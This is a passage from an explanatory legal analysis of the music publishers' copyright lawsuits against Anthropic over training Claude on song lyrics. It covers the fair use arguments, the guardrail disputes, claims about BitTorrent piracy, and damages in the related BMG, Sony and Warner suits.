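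In the first case, Anthropic has asked for summary judgment on the management-information claim. The publishers' motion covers only direct infringement and fair use, so this claim would still have to be decided even if they won that motion completely. In the second case, Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reported that Judge Lee had dismissed claims against Anthropic and Amodei in November 2026 but allowed the publishers to amend them. The dismissal presumably included the management-information claim, because PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026) shows that it was one of the few Anthropic had asked her to dismiss. On 24 February 2027, she is due to hear Anthropic's motion against the equivalent claim in the BMG case.

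## Is training Claude on lyrics fair use?

No American court appears to have decided whether training an AI model on song lyrics is fair use. In the first case, the publishers and Anthropic have each asked Judge Lee to answer that question without a trial. She heard their arguments in October 2026 and does not appear to have ruled as of early December. The closest precedents are two June 2025 rulings about books, in which judges of her court sided with AI companies on training but disagreed about how AI can harm the market for human writing.

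### Two rulings about books

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, book authors sued Anthropic for copying their work to train Claude. Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) reports that Judge Alsup found it fair use to train on the books and to digitise books Anthropic had bought, but not to keep a permanent library of pirated books. Alsup's order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California says Anthropic downloaded at least five million books from one pirate library and two million from another. The piracy claims were to "proceed toward trial", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025). Anthropic later settled them for $1.5 billion.

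Two days after Alsup's order, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms*, a similar suit over Meta's language models. But EconoTimes reported that he warned AI training would not be fair use in many circumstances. The News International's *Anthropic faces its next fair use test over song lyrics* (2026) said the two judges "didn't fully agree".

Alsup and Chhabria disagreed mainly about competition from new works that don't copy existing ones. Alsup compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write well. The children may grow up to write competing books, but copyright law does not protect authors from that competition. Chhabria rejected the comparison because a class of children cannot produce as many works as one person with a language model. He argued that a flood of cheap AI-written works could reduce sales of human ones and weaken the incentive to write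 them. He expected this theory, called market dilution, to win many cases for copyright owners, but the authors suing Meta had offered too little evidence of it.

| | *Bartz* (Alsup) | *Kadrey* (Chhabria) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of training | Transformative | Transformative |
| Lost fees for training licences | Do not count as harm | Do not count as harm |
| Competition from new AI-written works | Does not count as harm | Counts, and can decide a case |
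| Copies of the authors' books in the output | Would have made it "a different case" | Would make harm easier to find |
| Result on training | Fair use | Fair use, for lack of evidence of harm |

Each side can therefore cite both rulings. According to PayAuthors, Anthropic points out that both judges found training transformative and refused to count lost training fees. The publishers answer that neither group of authors had shown infringing output, whereas the publishers have Claude's copies of the lyrics to all 499 songs. They also rely on Chhabria's dilution theory.

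Judge Lee can disagree with either colleague, because one district judge's ruling does not bind another. In the March motion, Concord Music Group and the other publishers urged her to follow a 2025 Delaware decision, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross had copied Thomson Reuters' headnotes, which are short summaries of legal points in court decisions, to help build a rival legal research tool. The Delaware judge found that the use was not transformative and later allowed an immediate appeal. The publishers' comparison is strongest for answers in which Claude supplies lyrics, since those compete with lyric websites as Ross's tool competed with Thomson Reuters. It is weaker for Claude as a whole, because most of Claude's uses have nothing to do with songs.

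### Four briefs and the burden of proof

The publishers filed their motion on 23 March 2026, asking Judge Lee to find direct infringement of all 499 songs and to reject fair use. Anthropic filed its own motion on 20 April, asking her to find fair use. The publishers replied on 17 August and Anthropic on 8 September.

Judge Lee can also deny both motions and leave the case for trial. Anthropic has the burden of proving fair use, so gaps in the evidence could hurt it more than the publishers. In March 2025, the burden was instead on the publishers, who had to prove irreparable harm to get the ban on training they sought.

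### Did Anthropic copy lyrics to teach language or to supply lyrics?

The publishers base their argument about purpose on the Supreme Court's 2023 *Warhol* decision. Andy Warhol had made a series of images from Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince, and the Warhol Foundation later licensed one to a magazine for a story about Prince. Warhol had changed the look of the portrait, but Goldsmith also licensed her work to magazines. The Court held that the Foundation's license served much the same commercial purpose, which counted against fair use.

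The publishers argue that Anthropic trained Claude on lyrics so that Claude could answer requests for them and write new ones, purposes that songwriters' lyrics already serve. They add that Anthropic, which investors valued at $380 billion in February 2026, did this for profit. They think neither Alsup nor Chhabria gave enough weight to the commercial nature of training.

Anthropic describes its purpose more broadly. In its April motion, which PYMNTS quoted, it said that it had used lyrics to "help Claude understand human language" and that this would help people in science and other fields.

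The publishers objected that this describes the purpose of training in general. *Warhol* requires a court to examine the particular use the copyright owner complains about, here the copying of these lyrics. They said there was no evidence that song lyrics had helped Claude write computer code, solve equations or interpret X-rays. According to PayAuthors, they also argued in August that if Anthropic had no particular need for their lyrics, as it said, it had no justification for copying them.

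Anthropic replied that it needed the collection as a whole rather than each work in it. PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that a general-purpose model requires nearly everything publicly available on the internet, of which lyrics are a tiny fraction. If the 499 lyrics averaged 300 words each, they would total about 150,000 words, or one word in two million in a collection of 300 billion words.

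If a developer had to justify copying each text separately, it could justify hardly any, because almost any single text in a training collection is dispensable, even though building a model takes a great many of them. But if the need for text in general justified copying any particular text, no owner could ever object, however easy it would have been to leave that owner's work out. Lyrics are probably easier to leave out than most writing, because they are a recognisable kind of text and Anthropic had at some point assembled a collection that included the lyrics of the listed songs.

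The two sides also disagree about whether training and output are separate uses. Anthropic says they are, and that the publishers combine them to make training look like a scheme for copying lyrics. Separating them would make training easier to defend, because the judge would give less weight to the lyrics that Claude produced. It would make the outputs harder to defend, since supplying the words of "White Christmas" to someone who asks for them is hard to describe as transformative. Anthropic would then have to rely mainly on its argument that the user, not the company, made the copy.

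Judge Lee could also distinguish between stages of training. In the main stage, Claude learned from web text that happened to contain lyrics, which fits Anthropic's account. The fine-tuning data that allegedly rewarded accurate lyrics fits that account less well. If the publishers can prove that allegation and connect the data to Claude, they will have much better evidence than the web text that the training was meant to supply lyrics.

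### What do the guardrails prove?

Anthropic cites its guardrails as evidence of its purpose in copying the lyrics. It argues that a company building a lyrics service would not have installed software to stop the service from giving out lyrics, especially when anyone can already read them free online. The strength of this argument depends on when the guardrails began, which is still in dispute. If Anthropic added them only after the publishers sued, they would be weak evidence of why it had copied the lyrics earlier.

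The publishers cite the same guardrails as evidence that Anthropic controls Claude's answers. They have also described the agreement as Anthropic's concession on the merits of their claims about those answers.

The agreement is poor evidence of an admission, because the publishers signed a clause saying that it contains no admissions. Federal rules of evidence also generally bar a party from using an opponent's later precautions to prove fault, but allow their use to prove control if the opponent disputes control. If that rule applies to guardrails, the publishers' argument about control is safer than their argument about admission.

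The publishers have better evidence of an admission in Dario Amodei's testimony. According to their motion, he testified that models shouldn't output copyrighted content "because it's—it's against the law to do so". This undermines any claim that word-for-word lyrics in Claude's answers are fair use. But it is not an admission that training is unlawful, and it doesn't settle whether Anthropic or the user is responsible for a particular answer.

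The guardrails also affect which precedent fits. In *Bartz*, Alsup could consider training separately from Claude's outputs partly because nobody alleged that copies had passed through Anthropic's filters to users. The more effective the guardrails were, the more this case resembles that one. Anthropic cites expert analysis that its current guardrails are "extremely effective", but the publishers are suing over what Claude has already done, including under earlier guardrails. Current performance is more relevant to future effects on the market.

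The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital civil liberties group that supports Anthropic in the case, warned in a footnote to its brief that guardrails may block lawful uses and mislead people about what fair use allows. For example, a strict filter would stop Claude from helping a critic quote a few lines of a song in a review. The group partly disagrees with both sides, since the publishers want stronger guardrails and Anthropic presents them as a virtue.

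### The nature of lyrics and the amount copied

The publishers have the stronger argument on the second factor, the nature of the work. They cite *Leadsinger v. BMG*, a 2008 case about karaoke machines, in which the Ninth Circuit placed song lyrics within "the core of copyright protection". But Alsup and Chhabria both counted this factor in favour of the authors, who still lost on training.

The third factor is the amount copied, and the publishers point out that Anthropic used all or nearly all of each lyric. A model learns more about how language works from complete texts than from scattered lines, but copying whole lyrics could also make Claude a substitute for a lyrics site.

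Fair use can also depend on how much of a work reaches the public. In *Authors Guild v. Google*, an appeals court allowed Google to copy entire books for a searchable database that showed users only short snippets. Anthropic's guardrails are similarly supposed to keep complete lyrics from users. However, Google's limits were a fixed part of its service, while the publishers have examples of Claude supplying whole songs.

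Copying even a small part of a work can also fall outside fair use. The publishers cite *Harper & Row v. The Nation*, in which the Supreme Court rejected fair use for a magazine that printed about 300 words from former president Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir of more than 200,000 words. That is about 0.15% of the memoir, but 300 words may be an entire song. A verse that looks trivial beside Claude's training data can be a large part of the publisher's song.

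### Does Claude replace licensed lyrics?

The fourth factor, market harm, has several parts. The simplest is that people may get existing lyrics from Claude instead of from a licensed source such as Genius, Spotify or Apple Music. Fans use these services to look up a song, identify one from a remembered line or find a translation. The publishers say Claude has answered all three kinds of request with their lyrics.

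Anthropic responded in September with expert analysis concluding that Claude has not reduced interest in lyrics online. If people visit lyrics sites as often as before, Claude has probably not replaced them so far. But interest in lyrics is an imperfect measure of what the publishers earn. A licensed lyrics site might keep its visitors and still demand a lower fee because a competitor pays nothing.

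The publishers also say that they do not have to prove a past loss. In *McGucken v. Pub Ocean*, a 2022 case about photographs, the Ninth Circuit asked whether the use, if it became widespread, would harm the potential market. One AI company that freely answered requests for lyrics might make no visible difference to lyrics sites, but ten might ruin them.

The answer then depends on which conduct the judge imagines becoming widespread. The publishers would have a strong case if every developer gave out lyrics as Claude allegedly did in 2023, but this kind of harm would be small if every developer trained on lyrics and blocked nearly all requests for them.

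The publishers describe a related loss in the market for derivative works. They license lyrics for remixes, sheet music, karaoke products, greeting cards and merchandise, and say Claude competes with these when it mixes their lyrics with other text. They can argue this even if Claude doesn't reproduce a complete song, but an altered line in a birthday poem is a less obvious substitute for sheet music than a full lyric is for a lyrics site.

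### New lyrics and market dilution

Dilution is the part of the market argument that matters most for the future, because guardrails against copying do not stop Claude from writing new lyrics that compete with those of human songwriters.

The publishers say this costs them money in two ways. A customer can ask Claude for a lyric instead of hiring a songwriter, and AI-written songs can take a share of streaming income. A service such as Spotify divides a pool of money among rights holders according to how often people play their songs, so every play of an AI-written song leaves less for other rights holders.

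Suppose a service has $1 million to divide among music publishers, and one company's songs receive 10% of all plays. That company gets $100,000. If AI-written songs then take 2% of plays, drawn evenly from all other songs, the company's share falls to 9.8% and it loses $2,000. If they take 20%, it loses $20,000. The number of AI songs uploaded doesn't directly affect the payment, because the service divides the money by plays.

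In a brief supporting the publishers, the RIAA and seven other music groups relied heavily on upload figures. The streaming service Deezer was receiving more than 30,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in September 2025 and more than 50,000 by November, about a third of all new music. The figure was nearly 90,000 by October 2026, according to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, but these tracks accounted for only 1–3% of plays. Dilution on Deezer was therefore real but much smaller than the uploads suggested. The music groups also cited a forecast by CISAC, a federation of societies that collect royalties for creators, that generative AI could cut creators' revenue by 24% within two years.

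Anthropic's most effective reply relied on Universal's own statement to investors. In March 2026, the month the publishers filed their motion, Universal told investors that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue". Anthropic repeated the point in September, adding that Universal had publicly said generative AI was not doing competitive harm to music publishing. The investor statement damages the publishers' case because companies have legal reasons to be accurate with investors, but it is not conclusive. A loss can be immaterial to a company of Universal's size and still be large for songwriters. The publishers can also repeat that the test is what would happen if the practice became widespread.

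The publishers have a harder problem with causation. Claude writes lyrics but does not produce finished songs, and some music generators have their own software for writing lyrics. To blame Anthropic for AI songs on Spotify, the publishers have to connect those songs to Claude or persuade Judge Lee to consider the combined effect of all AI companies that train on lyrics. They also have to show that training on their lyrics in particular made a difference. If a model trained on old songs, poems and licensed lyrics could write nearly as well, most of the competition would have happened anyway.

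Anthropic argues that Claude learns language from many kinds of writing, including lyrics, so the company cannot easily say that Claude learned nothing about songwriting from lyrics. But because lyrics were such a small part of the training data, it can argue that the publishers' 499 contributed very little.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation objects to the whole theory. Copyright protects an author's words but not a style, subject or theme, so anyone may write another breakup song. The group argues that if a new song takes no protected words, the original songwriter has no legal right to avoid the competition. It compares songwriters to the portrait painters who feared the camera, and says Congress should decide whether AI requires new rules.

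The music groups reply that the copying has already happened by the time Claude writes a new song. Training involves copying complete lyrics, which is ordinarily infringement unless a defence applies. The fair use statute requires courts to consider the effect of that use on the market, and does not limit that effect to sales lost to copies. The U.S. Copyright Office took a similar view in a 2025 report, warning that AI output could dilute markets for the kinds of work in the training data.

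The statute's wording supports the groups, but the Foundation has a good point about the purpose of copyright. A human songwriter who illegally downloads 499 lyrics, studies them and writes a hit has infringed by downloading them, but nobody would normally count the hit's success as damage to those 499 songs. Chhabria answers that scale makes a difference. Neither the Supreme Court nor the Ninth Circuit appears to have decided who is right.

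### Lost fees for AI training

The publishers' remaining claim of market harm is that Anthropic avoided paying for training licences. They say copyright owners have signed hundreds of agreements with AI developers, and that they themselves have licensed songs for training to companies including Udio and Klay Vision. Both make AI music products, so these deals are better evidence of a market for training on music than of one for training language models on lyrics. But the publishers rely on a 2019 case in which the Ninth Circuit found that a photographer's licences for a "handful" of works were enough to show that a market was more than hypothetical.

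The main objection is that the argument is circular, because the publishers are owed these fees only if training requires a licence. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both accepted this objection, so the publishers most need Judge Lee to depart from the earlier rulings on this point. The Association of American Publishers' *Brief of Amici Curiae AAP, N/MA, STM, and Authors Guild* (2026), backed by book, news and academic groups, asks her to do so, contending that the two judges ignored the Supreme Court's instruction to consider harm to markets for derivative uses.

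The publishers can answer that courts also count markets that are likely to develop, and they can show much more licensing in 2026 than they could in 2024. But licensing deals do not prove that the law requires them, because companies sometimes pay for access to better data or to avoid a lawsuit they think they would win.

The two sides also disagree about how a duty to license would affect AI development. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argues that only a few very rich companies could afford it. Its example is Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of more than 9.5 petabytes of web data. According to a study the foundation cites, at least 64% of the large language models published from 2019 to 2023 used the archive. Nobody could find and pay the owner of every page. The music groups answer that their industry already has organisations to identify songs and distribute royalties, and that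 Google, Meta and Amazon license music on a large scale.

Both points are partly persuasive. A few companies control so many popular songs that Anthropic could license a large share of them without contacting the owner of every web page. But a ruling that training on lyrics requires a licence might be hard to limit to lyrics. The publishers quote Chhabria's view that it is "ridiculous" to suggest adverse copyright rulings would stop AI technology, though he did not say what licences would cost a small developer.

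### Who else has told the judge what to do

Groups outside the lawsuit filed six friend-of-the-court briefs to inform or persuade the judge. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World lists two for the publishers, one from music groups and one from book, news and academic publishers with the Authors Guild. The four for Anthropic came from copyright law professors, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Chamber of Progress with Engine, and the technology trade groups CCIA and NetChoice with A.I. Progress. The blog's author disclosed taking part in the professors' brief.

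The book and news groups worry that a ruling about lyrics would weaken their own licences, as Publishers Weekly's *Publishers, Media Groups Back Concord Music Group's Suit Against Anthropic* (2026) reported. They emphasise what it costs to produce reliable text, including editing, fact-checking and investigations that can take reporters months, and argue that this quality makes their work especially useful for training. They also cite the research in which Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues extracted nearly complete books from commercial models, and argue that a model that stores a text has copied it without transforming it. That argument would apply to lyrics even if guardrails keep the stored text from users. But it covers only texts that a model has memorised, and the research suggests that models memorise far from all of the texts they are trained on.

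The Electronic Frontier Foundation emphasizes the people who use AI, including artists who make images with it and people with disabilities who find AI-generated descriptions easier to use than ordinary websites. It also compares Claude to Sony's videotape recorder, which film studios once called a deadly threat but which later gave them a profitable rental market. These examples are good reasons not to assume that AI-assisted work lacks human creativity. But most concern images and general information, so they help little in deciding whether Claude may learn from song lyrics without a licence.

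### The hearings of October 2026

Judge Lee heard the cross-motions in a daylong session in San Jose on 21 October. Law360 reported that she appeared open to Anthropic's argument that training on lyrics is fair use, and that she said "mash-up" lyrics produced by AI might be fair use too.

The publishers had argued that a mash-up is simply an unlicensed remix. They can cite *Dr. Seuss v. ComicMix*, a Ninth Circuit decision that Judge Lee has to follow. In 2020 that court rejected fair use for a book that combined Dr. Seuss's text and drawings with *Star Trek*, because it repackaged the originals without commenting on them. But the book contained close copies of many of Seuss's illustrations. It is hard to give a single answer for all mash-ups, because a Claude response that borrows half a line may take too little to infringe at all, while one that keeps a whole chorus and changes the girl's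 name is closer to the Seuss case.

Judge Lee also questioned the publishers about dilution. Their lawyer, Matt Oppenheim, said Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics over six months, according to EconoTimes. Lee asked how Claude's ability to write lyrics supported the publishers' claim that demand for their songs was under threat. Anthropic's lawyer, Sonal Mehta, said the publishers had identified no specific market harm from Claude or any other large language model.

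The publishers cannot answer the judge's question with the number of requests alone. They would need to know how many of the lyrics reached the market and what they replaced there. The requests come to about 650 a day, and many people who ask for a song want something like a joke for a colleague's leaving party, not a track to release. Even if every request had led to a song on Deezer, those songs would have amounted to little more than 1% of the AI tracks it was receiving each day in November 2025. If Oppenheim's figure came from the records the court had ordered Anthropic to produce, it dates from late 2023 and early 2024 and probably understates how often people ask now.

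A second hearing followed on 30 October, a date set aside for the remaining motions about expert witnesses. This time the hearing was more difficult for Anthropic. Law360 reported that Judge Lee called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and said she had an "overarching concern" that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output.

The judge's frustration is understandable, because the categories affect nearly every fair use factor. Fair use is hardest to defend for exact lyrics, which could directly substitute for the originals. For mangled lyrics and mash-ups, she has to decide how much Claude took from the originals and what it did with that material. New lyrics may contain no copying, so they matter only as evidence that training caused market dilution. The judge learns little about the answers in between if Anthropic defends all of Claude's output by pointing to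 the new lyrics, or if the publishers attack all of it by pointing to the exact copies.

She could decide the categories separately, for example by finding that the main stage of training was fair use and leaving exact copies in Claude's answers for trial. That would be a major victory for Anthropic and other AI developers, but it might not reduce the amount at stake in the first case. The publishers say they have answers from Claude that copy all 499 lyrics exactly or nearly exactly. If they proved that Anthropic was responsible for those answers and had infringed wilfully, the maximum award for infringement would still be about $75 million.

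Judge Charles Breyer, of the same court, may rule first in *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, a copyright suit over language models. He had scheduled a hearing on the defendants' motion for summary judgment for 30 October, the same day as Judge Lee's second hearing. The Association of American Publishers (2026) and two other groups had asked in August to file a brief opposing that motion. No ruling in that case appears to be public either. Breyer's decision would not bind Judge Lee, but it could give her a third view of whether market dilution counts.

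## Why did publishers file new lawsuits after the agreement?

The publishers filed a second lawsuit because they learned in 2025 that Anthropic had downloaded millions of pirated books, and Judge Lee would not let them add this to the first case. They say some of those books contained their songs. The agreement did not prevent the new suit because it covered only lyrics in Claude's answers and let the publishers keep pursuing all their claims. BMG, Sony and Warner had no agreement with Anthropic and sued over their own songs in 2026.

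### How the publishers learned about the pirated books

The evidence came from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the book authors' suit. Anthropic had used BitTorrent, a system for sharing large files, to copy books from two pirate collections, Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Music publishers care about such collections because they include songbooks and sheet music, which usually print the lyrics under the notes. According to Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers Want to Add Download Claim to Anthropic AI Suit* (2025), the publishers said they learned of the copying from Judge Alsup's July 2025 order letting the authors sue as a class. They said LibGen held more than a thousand illegal copies of sheet music.

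The downloads raised doubts about Anthropic's account of where its lyrics came from. In January 2024, the company had told the Tennessee court that any lyrics in its training data had come with the rest of the web text. That could still be true, because downloading a songbook doesn't prove Anthropic trained a model on it. But the publishers argued that Anthropic had hidden its use of BitTorrent, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Piracy claims can't be added to music publishers' copyright case against Anthropic*.

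On 8 September 2025, Magistrate Judge van Keulen ordered Anthropic to give the publishers the text and metadata of its LibGen and PiLiMi datasets within three days, along with unredacted briefs from *Bartz*. They could then search the books for their own songs. But PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata* (2026) notes that she put off their request for every document about BitTorrent until Judge Lee had decided whether piracy belonged in the case.

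### The attempt to widen the first case

The publishers had asked Judge Lee on 11 August for permission to file a new complaint. According to PayAuthors' *Judge denies music publishers' request to add BitTorrent claims* (2026), they wanted to add the downloads to their existing claims and to allege that Anthropic had also distributed their songs by uploading them to other BitTorrent users. Anthropic called this an attempt to create a "Bartz II".

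Judge Lee refused on 8 October, after a hearing. Her written order cites the reasons she gave in court without repeating them, so the public account of them comes from reporters. *Anthropic won't face US claims over shadow libraries from music publishers* (Miller, 2025) quotes her as saying "I don't see any diligence". Music Business Worldwide, citing Bloomberg Law, reported that she faulted the publishers for failing to investigate the piracy allegations.

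Diligence matters because a party that wants to add claims late in a case generally needs a good reason for the delay. The exchange of evidence was due to end on 21 October, and the original deadline had been in April. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *No Bartz II* (2025) reported that the publishers wanted two more months and that Judge Lee gave them three weeks.

The publishers filed their motion within weeks of the July order, so the delay that counted against them must have come earlier. They had been suing Anthropic over its training data for almost two years and could have asked sooner how it acquired books. They said Anthropic had concealed this. Both may be true, since the publishers could have failed to ask while Anthropic did not volunteer the information.

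*Does Concord Music now face claim preclusion on Anthropic's alleged bittorrenting* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025), published two days after the hearing, discussed whether the refusal would also block a separate suit. Claim preclusion stops a party from suing again over a matter that an earlier case decided or that the party should have raised in that case. The rule normally requires a final judgment, which the first case did not have. Anthropic could still raise the objection if the first case ends before the second.

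### Why downloading can be judged separately from training

A separate piracy claim could win the publishers damages even if they lose on training. Judge Alsup found that training on books was fair use but keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. If Judge Lee follows that reasoning, Anthropic may owe nothing for training on lyrics but could still owe damages for the downloads.

The legal basis for the new lawsuits is that downloading a book and training a model on it involve different copies, and each copy needs a justification. Suppose a songbook costs $30. A company that downloads it from a pirate site may train the same model as one that buys the book and scans it, but the publisher loses a $30 sale, whether or not the model ever produces a lyric.

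The opposing argument is that a download made to train a model is the first step of training, so a court should judge the two together. Judge Chhabria took roughly this view of Meta's downloads in *Kadrey*. The argument is weaker for books that a company keeps for other purposes or never uses in training.

BitTorrent adds another kind of copying, which is uploading. It divides a file into pieces, and each user's computer downloads pieces from other users while offering them the pieces it already has. A computer that has received 50 of a songbook's 200 pieces can start sending those 50 to strangers. A user can limit uploading, so the publishers will need evidence of what Anthropic's computers sent. Training does not require uploading books, which makes uploading the hardest part of the process to defend as fair use.

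### The quarrel over confidential material

After Judge Lee kept piracy out of the first case, a new suit was the obvious next step. Anthropic worried that the publishers' law firm, Oppenheim + Zebrak, would use confidential evidence from the first case to prepare it. The protective order allows the parties to use such evidence "only for prosecuting, defending, or attempting to settle this litigation", and Anthropic asked van Keulen to clarify what that meant.

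Anthropic accused the publishers of treating its documents as a "reference library for future matters" in its *Defendant's Reply in Support of Motion for Clarification of Protective Order*, filed on 15 December 2025. Anthropic said the publishers thought they could consult confidential material while preparing another suit, as long as they did not specifically disclose or rely on it in the new complaint.

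The disagreement had escalated over a list of songs. Anthropic was willing to hand it over if the publishers confirmed that they could not use it as the basis for future claims. Anthropic asked repeatedly by email and phone, but the publishers refused. The court then ruled that the list needed no special protection because the existing order already limited its use. The two sides still disagreed about what that order allowed.

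Anthropic also complained that the publishers' law firm had used confidential information from *Bartz* about the alleged use of LibGen in Anthropic's guardrails to demand evidence on the same subject in the publishers' case. An output filter needs reference texts, which a pirated library such as LibGen could supply. The firm's lawyers said their requests about torrenting rested only on public filings. Anthropic replied that this did not explain the request about guardrails.

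The publishers relied on a 1993 Ninth Circuit decision, *Dual-Deck*, in which the court refused to read a protective order so literally that lawyers would need "total amnesia" before taking another case. Anthropic accepted that lawyers may use what they generally know, but objected to them deliberately searching confidential documents for material to support a new suit. It also pointed out that the order in *Dual-Deck* covered all the evidence exchanged, while the order in this case covers only confidential evidence.

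Anthropic has the better argument on the wording, because preparing a second lawsuit is not prosecuting the first. It also warned that companies would resist handing over documents if opponents could search them for new claims. That concern is serious because many cases in the district use the same model order. But a ban on such searches is hard to enforce, because a lawyer who has read a document cannot easily show which later idea came from it. The publishers could also learn about the torrenting from *Bartz*'s public rulings.

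The publishers accused Anthropic of using the order to "immunize" itself from future suits. They also said it had identified no actual violation and was asking for a ruling on a hypothetical question. Anthropic answered that it couldn't identify a violation because the publishers would not say how they were using its documents, and it suggested the court ask the firm directly. No ruling on the request appears to be public.

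### The second case

The publishers sued again on 28 January 2026, six weeks after Anthropic's brief. The plaintiffs named in Concord Music Group (2026) include more companies from the same three groups, many of them Universal subsidiaries. According to Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers File Fresh Anthropic AI Suit With Piracy Claim* (2026), the new suit includes the piracy claim the publishers could not add to the old one. The case went to Judge Lee after the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Related Case Order* (2026).

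The suit is much broader than a piracy case. PayAuthors' *Music publishers file a second suit against Anthropic* (2026) reports that the publishers listed 714 works for the torrenting claim but 20,517 for the claims about training and Claude's answers. This makes a large difference to the potential damages. At the maximum of $150,000 for each work, the arithmetic is:

20,517 works × $150,000 = about $3.08 billion

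714 works × $150,000 = about $107 million

Most of the widely reported $3 billion therefore depends on the claims about training and Claude's answers. If Anthropic defeated both, the 714 torrented works would account for at most about 3.5% of that sum. The minimum award for all 20,517 works is about $15.4 million.

The torrenting claim may also be too late. Copyright owners have three years to sue, and courts in California generally count from when the owner discovered the infringement or reasonably should have. The downloads were in June 2021 and July 2022, according to findings in *Bartz*, so both were more than three years old when the publishers filed. They say they learned of the torrenting only in July 2025. Anthropic could answer that the publishers should have found out sooner and point to Judge Lee's remark about diligence, though she was deciding a different question.

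In her April 2026 order, Judge Lee of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the exchange of evidence on the new piracy claims go ahead whatever happened in the first case. She also asked the parties whether they could deal with a representative group of songs first. At one hour per song, checking the ownership and registration of all 20,517 songs would take a lawyer about ten years of full-time work.

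### The claims against Amodei and Mann

The publishers also sued two of Anthropic's co-founders personally. They allege that Benjamin Mann took part in the torrenting and that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, discussed and authorised it.

Naming executives as defendants puts their own money at risk, unless the company or an insurer pays for them, and makes their decisions a central part of the case. It doesn't multiply the damages. When several people are responsible for the same infringement, the copyright owner generally gets one award for each work, which those people owe jointly.

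On 3 August 2026, Amodei asked Judge Lee to dismiss the direct infringement claim against him. According to Music Business Worldwide, his lawyers said the publishers had devoted nearly 200 paragraphs to copying by others but alleged "zero facts of any unlawful copying by Dr. Amodei himself". They argued that the allegations described, at most, contributory infringement, a separate claim that he did not ask the judge to dismiss.

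The publishers replied on 31 August that a chief executive who authorises or directs copying is directly liable for it, according to PayAuthors. If a manager tells an employee to photocopy a songbook, it would be strange for the manager to escape responsibility because the employee made the copies. The dispute is over whether that responsibility is direct or contributory. A direct infringer can be liable without meaning to infringe, whereas a contributory claim requires proof of intent, especially since the Supreme Court's *Cox* decision. An order to download from a pirate library would be fairly good evidence of intent, so Amodei would still face a substantial claim if the direct one failed.

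Neither motion appears to have challenged the torrenting claim against Mann, whom the publishers accuse of more direct involvement.

### The missing examples and the November dismissal

Anthropic filed its own motion the same day as Amodei. It asked Judge Lee to dismiss the claim about removing copyright management information and the part of the direct infringement claim that concerned Claude's answers, but not the claims about torrenting or training.

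Anthropic said that after years of litigation and several versions of the complaint, the publishers had not given "even a single example" of an answer from Claude that infringed any of the 20,517 works. The publishers alleged that Claude still reproduced their lyrics. According to Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive*, they called Anthropic's arguments "thin challenges" that ignored their extensive allegations.

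The publishers could point to their evidence from the first case, since a model that could reproduce lyrics from those 499 songs could probably reproduce lyrics from many others. But some of that evidence dates from 2023, so it is a weak guide to what Claude would do now.

The publishers could simply ask a current version of Claude for the lyrics to the songs in the second case. If Claude supplied any, they could add the answers to their complaint. They could also send Anthropic a notice under the agreement, which covers any song they own or control while the first case is pending. If they asked for all 20,517 songs and got no lyrics, Anthropic would have much better evidence that its guardrails work than either side has yet made public.

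Judge Lee dismissed claims against Anthropic and Amodei on 4 November 2026 but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint. Neither her reasons nor an amended complaint appears to be public. The dismissal probably covered only the claims that Anthropic and Amodei had challenged. If so, the torrenting and training claims against Anthropic and the contributory claim against Amodei remain, and most of the $3 billion is still at stake.

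### BMG, Sony and Warner

BMG sued in March 2026 over 493 compositions. In its complaint, BMG (2026) accused Anthropic of copying text from websites with automated tools, torrenting pirated files and uploading further copies to the public. At the maximum award, BMG would receive about $74 million, close to the figure in the first case.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked Judge Lee to dismiss BMG's claim about answers from any Claude model released after the first case began in October 2023. According to PayAuthors, Anthropic argued that all six of BMG's examples came from a 2023 declaration by the publishers' investigator, and that BMG had said later models had stronger guardrails. If Judge Lee agrees, BMG could still pursue its claims over training and over answers from the early models, which Anthropic did not ask her to dismiss.

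Anthropic objects that BMG's examples are too old. In the publishers' second case, it objected that there were no examples. Both objections are reasonable, because the plaintiffs can test current models themselves. But they cannot see other users' conversations until a court orders Anthropic to produce them.

Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music sued on 28 August 2026. Universal was already in court, so the publishing arms of all three major music companies were now suing Anthropic (Music Business Worldwide, *Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic in multi-billion dollar lawsuit*, 2026). The new plaintiffs named songs including "Eye of the Tiger" and "All I Want for Christmas Is You", and put the total in the tens of thousands. At the maximum award, 20,000 songs would again come to $3 billion.

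Their claims closely resemble those in the second case. They accuse Anthropic, Amodei and Mann of direct infringement by torrenting, and also accuse the two executives of contributory infringement. They accuse Anthropic alone of other direct infringement and of removing copyright management information. None of the four claims depends on showing that Claude's users infringed. Claims that do depend on this became harder to make after *Cox*.

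Sony and Warner also allege that Anthropic copied lyrics from Musixmatch and LyricFind, two of the intermediaries that pay publishers for licences, according to Hong. Law360's *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over 'Brazen' IP Theft* reports that they accuse it of "destructively scanning" printed music. The scanning allegation may be the weaker of the two, since Alsup allowed Anthropic to digitise books it had bought.

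Besides money, the two companies want the destruction of infringing copies, an account of Claude's training data and an order barring Anthropic from using their works. Claims Journal's *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over Songs Used in AI Training* (2026) quotes their argument that Anthropic regards its $1.5 billion settlement with authors as "just the cost of doing business".

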